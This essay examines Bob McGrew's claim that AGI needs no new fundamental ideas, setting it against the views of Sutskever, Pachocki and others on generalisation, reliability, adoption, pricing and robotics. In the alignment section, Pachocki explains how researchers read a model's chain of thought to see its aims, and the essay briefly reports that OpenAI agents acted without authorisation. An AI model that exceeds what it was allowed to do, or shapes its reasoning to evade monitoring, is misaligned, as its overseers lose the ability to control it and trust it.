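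Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A model can do brilliantly on a hard programming test, yet introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the first, because labs collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that researchers also choose reinforcement learning tasks with the benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models are less useful than their scores suggest.

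People show that better learning is possible. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. Evolution might explain some of this, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years, but it less easily explains how well people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Sutskever infers that people have a better learning method.

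One candidate for part of that method is a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and until then it learns nothing. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. A model with a good value function could learn from a dead end as soon as it recognised one. But Sutskever says that anything a lab can do with a value function it can also do without one, only less efficiently. By McGrew's standards, a value function would probably be a refinement. Sutskever says he has views on the deeper principle but can't discuss them freely, so nobody outside his company can judge whether that principle is new.

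He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, a range that starts before 2035. He told Patel that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out". According to the AI news site The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements without stalling, but "something important" to still be missing. Continued progress alone therefore can't show whether he or McGrew is right.

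They also differ on where a new idea would come from. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that people outside the frontier labs probably no longer see the interesting ideas in reasoning, and that he used to read academic papers that had rediscovered things OpenAI already knew. Sutskever, by contrast, points out that the experiments in the original transformer paper used at most 64 graphics chips from 2017. The transformer is the first of McGrew's three ideas, and it did not need the biggest computer in the world. A lab needs a lot of compute to build the best system, but much less to show that an idea works.

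Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1 and o3, thinks current models can't learn from their mistakes, and he left the company to work on this problem. In a January 2026 interview after his departure, covered in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he said that a model that fails has no very good way to update its beliefs and internal knowledge. He wouldn't call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of the podcast on which McGrew had appeared earlier, he estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence and argues for agents that never stop learning from their own experience.

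### Whether models already learn continually

Pachocki agrees that the goal is continual learning, the ability to go on learning while in use. He told his interviewer it is "really the thing we're building", and he is confused by the idea that the current path doesn't lead there. GPT-3 excited researchers because it could learn in context, picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In his view, OpenAI scaled up the GPT models to improve this ability, and it uses reinforcement learning to make them learn in context more efficiently. He accepts that there are more ideas to find, but expects many of the improvements to come from scale.

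This is the best reply McGrew's side has, and it depends on what a model can carry from one task to the next. What a model learns in context is lost when the context ends, so if it solves a problem on Monday and starts afresh on Tuesday, it needs a record of what it learned. In June 2025, McGrew wondered whether an agent could write a specification detailed enough for another agent, or the same agent the next day, to make progress on the same software. He treated this as an open question for the next couple of years. Notes can certainly preserve facts about a project, but it is less clear that they can preserve a skill that took months of practice. Sutskever has that kind of skill in mind when he describes a future superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who still has to learn a profession.

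All three men also have a stake in the answer. Pachocki is defending his employer's research programme. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion and promises a different technical approach. McGrew invests in companies that build on today's models.

### What the mathematical results add

OpenAI used mathematics to guide its reasoning work because a math problem can be arbitrarily hard and still have a definite answer. Pachocki's example from early 2026 is First Proof, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists chose to represent their daily work. They gave entrants a week to solve them. One problem came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate, and he watched a model produce ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to find in a week or two. For at least one problem, the model found a much shorter proof than the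 intended one. In the autumn, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that current methods only rearrange human work. They also weaken Tworek's objection, at least within a single problem, since a long search for a proof involves many failed attempts. Pachocki sees a wider lesson, which is that a model working on a year-long mathematical problem has to assess its own partial progress, as it would in law or medicine. The final answer may be easy to check, but nobody can say exactly what counts as good work on the first day.

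Sutskever's objection still holds in a narrower form. Proofs are unusually easy to check once finished, and success in mathematics doesn't show that a model can learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of experience. Outsiders also can't tell whether McGrew's three ideas were enough, because the labs don't publish their full training methods and a fourth idea might not be evident from their results.

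### Whether video belongs to the same model

McGrew's claim that multimodality runs through the other ideas is easier to check. In December 2024 he said that new modalities usually start as separate models and later become part of the main one, as images and speech had. He said video had long been the exception. OpenAI had just released Sora, its video generator.

OpenAI has since closed Sora. Greg Brockman, now the company's president, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that Sora was "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series and that OpenAI couldn't pursue both for these applications. OpenAI is keeping image generation and speech because they use the GPT architecture. Sora is a diffusion model, a type of model that learns to turn random noise into a picture or video step by step. It contains a transformer but doesn't work by predicting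 the next word.

So McGrew was right about images and speech, but the joining had still not happened for video. How much this matters depends on what AGI has to do. Brockman believes the text models will reach AGI, which he defines by the intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and those may not require generating video. But it may matter for robots, and OpenAI is continuing the Sora research for robotics. McGrew has a stake in this too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Former Research Chief Raises $70M to Automate Manufacturing With AI* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that his startup, Arda, is developing a video model to analyse footage from factory floors and train robots with it. If machines that do physical work turn out to need a separate kind of model, his list will look incomplete for them, even if it holds for office work.

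### AGI without a turning point

McGrew doubts that anyone will be able to say when AGI arrived. In the interview on VoiceTube, he told Tan that people in 2018 would have described it as a model that could hold a conversation, pass the Turing test, look at things, write code and draw a picture. Such models had existed for years by early 2025, yet hardly anyone thought the question of AGI was settled. He calls the problem fractal because when AI automates one part of a job, a closer look at the rest reveals more parts, each with its own difficulties. Automation therefore spreads unevenly, and there is no single day when AGI arrives.

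Other insiders also have trouble with the term "AGI." Brockman said in 2026 that OpenAI was 70 to 80 percent of the way there, but that where to draw the line was more a feeling than a science. He said the models were superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some that people find basic, and that he would have called them AGI if someone had shown them to him five years earlier. Sutskever told Patel that the term arose in reaction to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs that could do nothing else. He thinks the term overshoots if taken literally, because even a human being isn't an AGI. People lack most knowledge and learn what they need as they go.

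McGrew deliberately describes life with AGI as dull. He imagines people riding to the office in self-driving cars and commanding armies of AIs, while still finding the work boring and the boss an idiot. He says exponentials are memoryless, so progress always seems to move at about the same pace to the people living through it. Sutskever isn't so sure, because although he agrees that huge investment figures feel abstract, he expects people to feel the economic effects very strongly.

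McGrew guesses that once intelligence is cheap and widely available, the scarce resource will be agency, meaning the ability to choose the right questions and projects and get things done. One of his hosts in December objected that a user might simply tell a future model to build a good company. McGrew answered that Sora, given a vague prompt, may produce a cooler video than the user could have imagined, but not the one the user wanted. However good the model becomes, he argued, someone has to supply the details that the prompt leaves out.

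The example shows that people will still have preferences to express, but AI could still become good at choosing worthwhile projects, and OpenAI is trying to build systems that are. Pachocki distinguishes an AI research intern from a fully automated researcher by how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. OpenAI aimed to have the intern by September 2026 and the researcher by March 2028. In spring 2026, Pachocki did not expect that year's systems to handle an instruction as broad as "go solve alignment". When Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he would tell the automated researcher to go and find AGI, Brockman said it would be something like that.

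If these plans succeed, agency may instead be scarce because people stop exercising it. Sutskever describes someone whose AI earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and sends them a short report, after which they tell it to keep going. He calls this precarious because the person no longer takes part. McGrew sees a milder form of this danger at home. His eight-year-old son used ChatGPT to plan an electronic buzzer and learned how the parts worked, but McGrew doesn't let him use it to write code while he is learning to program. He wants his children to understand the basics and believe they can carry out their own projects.

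### Intelligence, personality and the wrong aims

McGrew comes closest to discussing alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, when he distinguishes "thin" from "thick" problems. He calls intelligence thin because it generalises, so a model trained on mathematics also gets better at legal reasoning. Personality is thick because somebody has to think hard about how a model should behave. He says the people who do this well, such as Joanne Jang at OpenAI and Amanda Askell at Anthropic, understand human nature deeply and are not research practitioners. Turning their description into an actual personality is also a difficult research problem.

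He was talking about an appealing product, but the distinction also matters for safety. If intelligence spreads to new situations by itself and good behaviour has to be crafted, a model could become capable in situations for which nobody has shaped its behaviour. Pachocki worries about this case and asks what values a model falls back on when it meets something entirely new or becomes much smarter than before. He calls long-term value alignment a study of generalisation. Sutskever suspects that alignment is hard partly because models learn human values unreliably, for the same reason that they learn other things unreliably. If he is right, labs that manage without the missing idea may get systems that do most human work but whose values fail in unfamiliar conditions.

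McGrew's three-part claim lists what someone needs to make a model more intelligent. Even if it is entirely correct, a lab could still be unable to tell what a model is trying to do, or to stop it if the aim is wrong. Reasoning offers some help. Pachocki says OpenAI tries not to train the chain of thought to look good, so researchers can often read it to see what a model is trying to do. He wanted OpenAI to hide the full text from users, because a company that displays it will eventually have to train it to be polite and harmless, like anything else it ships. He doesn't regard reading the chain of thought as a complete solution, and he says the industry must be ready to make trade-offs and possibly slow down.

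McGrew barely discusses alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation in these interviews, so his views on them are unclear. In December 2024, when a host asked what society should be discussing as the models grew more capable, he talked about agency. His most alarming phrase, "game over for humanity", came up while he was puzzling over why companies adopted AI so slowly. He told Tan that people in 2018 would have expected models with today's abilities to put everyone out of work and then lead to that outcome, but that none of it was happening. This is some evidence about the models of early 2025, but it can't show that much more capable ones will be safe.

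He is more specific about two practical dangers, home robots and cyberattacks. He pointed out in December that a robot arm can kill and that a house with children is very unpredictable, so he expected robots to spread through warehouses and shops first. On cyberattacks, he told Sequoia Capital that AI's first effect on security is to make attacks much easier, which forces defenders to rely more on agents as well. He is an investor in Outtake, which sells this kind of defence and had OpenAI as a customer. He thought the models could already do the routine defensive work, and that the obstacle was organisations that hadn't changed how they operate. His warning assumes that a person decides to attack, but OpenAI's own agents have since acted without authorisation.

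## What stands between a capable model and finished work

McGrew thinks AI needs no new fundamental ideas, but he is puzzled by how slowly companies have adopted it. He attributes this mostly to practical problems. Models make too many mistakes and lack context that the people around them have, and most jobs include something models can't do.

### The cost of another nine

In the December 2024 interview transcribed by Wallstreetcn, McGrew called reliability the most immediate obstacle to useful agents. An agent that goes wrong in the first few minutes of an hour-long task wastes the hour, and one that can send emails or buy things can also embarrass its owner or lose them money. Early the next year, McGrew told Tan that, as a rule of thumb, going from 90 to 99 percent reliability, or from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes "maybe an order of magnitude increase in compute", according to VoiceTube.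 He thought each extra nine took a year or two of work. Labs could once make such a jump only by training a bigger model, but now they can also let the model think for longer.

A simple calculation, which isn't McGrew's, shows why the nines matter. If a task takes 50 steps, every step has to go right, and each step succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the 50th power.

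| Success per step | Chance of finishing all 50 | Relative compute under McGrew's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 1 |
| 99% | 61% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 100 |

Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so they may do better than this. Without such corrections, each step needs to work about 99.98 percent of the time for the whole task to succeed 99 percent of the time.

Taken literally, McGrew's rule means that ten times the compute cuts errors to a tenth. Extra thinking alone has reduced errors far less than that on hard problems. On the AIME exam, a hundredfold increase in o1's thinking cut its errors only fourfold. Routine office steps may be easier to make reliable than exam questions for gifted students, but the o1 figures suggest that labs can't add a nine of reliability with each tenfold increase in compute just by letting the same model think longer.

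Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, described a similar limit in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He said doubling the thinking compute may bring only a small gain, and that he rarely uses the slower Pro version of GPT-5.5 because he doesn't like waiting. (A small gain could still fit the rule, since halving the errors of a model that is right 98 percent of the time only gets it to 99 percent.) Dubois said an agent has some chance of making a mistake every couple of minutes, so the longer it runs, the more likely its final answer is to be wrong. OpenAI has worked on making those mistakes less likely. Progress had been fairly continuous, though it felt sudden to users, and he thinks OpenAI's models crossed a threshold around December 2025, when staff began to trust them with a significant part of their work.

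McGrew had described much the same pattern a year earlier. After a year, an impressive demo that is painful to use becomes good enough for a few purposes. After another year, it is surprisingly effective, though people still can't rely on it every time. He expects fields that can tolerate errors to be automated first.

METR's measurements show that models can sometimes complete much longer tasks than they can complete reliably. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a given probability. The METR results quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success but only 25 minutes for 80 percent. For o3, the figures were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. If GPT-5 had made errors at a constant rate, its 80 percent horizon would have been about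 44 minutes. The measured horizon was shorter, probably because some short tasks contain a difficulty that the model can't overcome. Even at a constant error rate, its horizon for 99 percent success would have been about two minutes. The figures don't include compute, so they can't confirm McGrew's factor of ten.

Horizons have since grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours with 50 percent success, nearly eight times as long as o3 could. The plausible range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's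 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its general capability index.

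### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even a reliable agent has to know what it is working on. McGrew says a consumer product can work with very little context, such as a favourite colour. An employee needs to know who their colleagues are, what the team has already tried and what people liked or disliked about it. Parts of this information are in Slack messages, documents and design files.

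Engineers can write connectors, programs that link a model to each of these sources, much as Palantir integrated its customers' data. The alternative is computer use, in which the model operates the mouse and keyboard as a person would. This works with almost any software, but McGrew estimated that it might need 10 or even 100 times as many tokens as a connector. It also takes more steps, so it has more chances to fail. If each step works 99 percent of the time, a connector that needs five calls succeeds about 95 percent of the time, while a task that needs 50 clicks succeeds only about 61 percent of the time. McGrew expected companies to use both, falling back on computer use where nobody had built a connector.

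Neither method helps with knowledge that exists only in people's heads. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that managers often don't know what their staff do, and that the staff can give examples but can't describe their workflow because they don't follow just one. Regulated industries such as healthcare are easier because companies there already work from a script, but even there a model can't just read the clinical guidelines and start making decisions.

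Distyl, a company that McGrew invests in and advises, works on this problem. It uses AI to interview a customer's employees and combines their answers with the customer's data to produce something a model can carry out. McGrew told founders that such businesses are fairly safe from the frontier labs because the labs won't train a special model for each company's small problem. He may be right, but he stands to profit if customers and investors agree with him.

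He also thinks companies have to change the work itself. He told Tan that when he was at Palantir, officials checking on a traveller might have to look through 20 databases. Faster searches would have helped a little, but a single search across all 20 changed the job. MIT research on manufacturing, described in PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing*, supports this view. It found that companies often add AI tools without changing the underlying processes, which limits the gains. Those that do reorganise tend to grow faster eventually, but their productivity dips first.

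### Jobs, tasks and code

McGrew says that AI automates tasks, and that a job consists of many tasks, usually including some that a model can't do. He compares this to an engineer who expects to finish a feature in two weeks but finds, once they start writing it, that it takes two months.

The leftover tasks can severely limit the gains. If AI instantly did 80 percent of the work in a job and a person still had to do the other 20 percent, that person could get at most five times as much done. McGrew doesn't expect AI to replace whole companies. He imagines people working either as lone geniuses, with computers that multiply what they can do, or as managers of firms made up mostly of AI. He likes startups that give AI the dull work clever people don't want, such as comparing prices for everything a company buys. This work mostly takes patience, so a model doesn't have to be brilliant to do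 it well.

Programming is the best test of these ideas so far. In December 2024, McGrew thought models were several orders of magnitude away from doing the work of a real software engineer. By June 2025 he was dividing that work according to how much taste it needed. Agents could fix bugs or translate an old program from COBOL into Python, because it is clear when they have succeeded. People still had to make design choices that would later affect the program's speed or how its interface could develop.

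He also said humans had to understand the code at a high level, so that when a project became too complicated for the AI, someone could break it into smaller problems. Engineers traditionally consider a large program that nobody understands a liability, and often find it easier to rewrite. McGrew thought agents had reduced this liability but not removed it. He expected product managers to build prototypes with AI and professionals to rebuild them properly. He thought programmers would keep combining hands-on work with background agents for a year or two, and said he didn't know what would happen after that.

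Dubois said that by 2026 OpenAI's staff were relying on models to build research tools and help train the next models, as well as to fix bugs, and that this made progress feel faster and faster. His account is compatible with McGrew's view that people need to understand the code, because engineers can hand over that much work and still do the design themselves.

METR suggested in a heavily redacted November 2026 study that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Yet the models METR tested that month couldn't design an evaluation that METR's staff wanted. That fits McGrew's distinction between work with a clear outcome and work that needs taste, though designing evaluations is a different skill from designing software.

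### Why an AI lawyer might be cheap

McGrew expects competition to push the price of agents down towards the cost of the compute they use. He told Sequoia Capital that founders who want to build an AI lawyer look at what human lawyers earn and hope to charge something similar. But lawyers are expensive because few people have the training and each can work only so many hours. Once a model can do the work, a company can run as many copies as its computing power allows, and other startups can build on the same frontier model and charge less. McGrew welcomes this because more people could afford legal help. Human lawyers would then charge for advice that depends on knowing the client and their business.

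This argument assumes that customers will switch to a cheaper agent. McGrew says a company can easily swap one frontier model for another, but he also says brand, network effects and economies of scale can still protect a business. His own habits show how strong a brand can be. He used o3 almost exclusively and saw no reason to switch because it was good enough, although he had heard that Google's Gemini 2.5 was really good.

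Trust can keep customers too. McGrew's financial adviser gives him better advice because she knows his whole portfolio and how much risk he will accept. An agent with the same information would have an advantage over a cheaper one without it.

Compute may also be scarce. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but each copy needs chips to run on, and if customers want more work than the available chips can do, the price of computing time will rise. Agents could then be expensive even if they sell for little more than their compute costs, with most of the profit going to whoever owns the chips. More reliable agents would also need more compute. Under McGrew's reliability rule, if an agent that is right 90 percent of the time uses $1 of compute, one that is right 99.9 percent of the time would use $100.

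Prices for a given quality have fallen. McGrew said in December 2024 that text of GPT-3's quality had become 100 times cheaper since that model came out. Labs are also trying to get the same accuracy from less thinking, and Dubois said GPT-5.5 ran about twice as fast on most tasks, according to The Transcript Desk. These gains make agents cheaper to run, but how much customers save depends on competition. Competition should work best in coding, where buyers can quickly see whether a program runs, but a client choosing a legal agent may not find out for years whether the contract was any good.

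### Work in the physical world

McGrew expects models to propose scientific hypotheses and work out how to test them before machines can run the experiments. He thinks whatever part of a process people haven't automated becomes the bottleneck. He joked to Tan that they might look back and wonder why science was going only 30 percent faster instead of 300 times faster.

In 2015 McGrew thought robots might be five years from becoming a real business, a view he now calls completely wrong. In December 2024 he again said five years, this time for wide use in warehouses, shops and other workplaces by the end of 2029, but he declined to predict when robots would enter homes. He also told Tan that robotics would have its "ChatGPT moment" within five years.

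McGrew's reason for trying robotics again is that robots can now build on large language models. A person can tell a robot what to do in ordinary speech, and the models' ability to interpret images gives the robot a head start on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI spent years on a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, but McGrew says the startup Physical Intelligence can solve a variety of problems in months, including folding laundry and packing egg crates.

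Training data for robots is still hard to get. McGrew thinks a truly general robot has to be trained on real-world demonstrations, because simulators do badly with soft objects. The internet supplied text for language models but has nothing comparable for robots. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* that one company, microagi, pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working. OpenAI disbanded its first robotics team for lack of data and has now hired 27 people to work on robot bodies, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*. McGrew remembers the closure mainly as a decision to focus on language, though the shortage of data would have made that decision easier.

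McGrew's forecast has three years left, and moving robots beyond trials is still hard enough to support a business. Bishop (2026), in *General Robotics, led by Microsoft vets*, described a startup with about a dozen customers that automates much of the engineering work that keeps robots stuck in pilot projects. Warehouses are further along. McGrew pointed out in 2024 that Amazon already used robots to move goods and was working on having robots pick them up.

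McGrew's company, Arda, aims to have robots eventually run factories by themselves. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, according to PYMNTS, that it was raising $70 million at a $700 million valuation. Arda launched publicly on October 20 with $232 million in total funding, including $160 million at a $1.5 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI’s former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation*).

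Arda's first product helps human workers. Its agent reads a product's design files, works out the order of assembly, lays out the workstations and writes the instructions. The defence company Anduril, Arda's first customer, found that basic instructions now take 15 minutes instead of 10 hours, and more complex engineering work takes about 2.5 hours instead of as much as 30. Its chief operating officer said the company would be behind on its production goals without the software. Anduril helped to develop the software, so it isn't an independent judge.

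Arda plans to build automated lines next. A factory can spend three to six months and nearly $1 million automating one assembly station and then have the product change before the line is ready, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Arda Raises $232M to Make Factories Reconfigure at Software Speed* (2026). A worker can learn a revised instruction in a day. Arda hopes its agents will eventually reprogram robots in days, but for now engineers review each step of its plans and people assemble the products.
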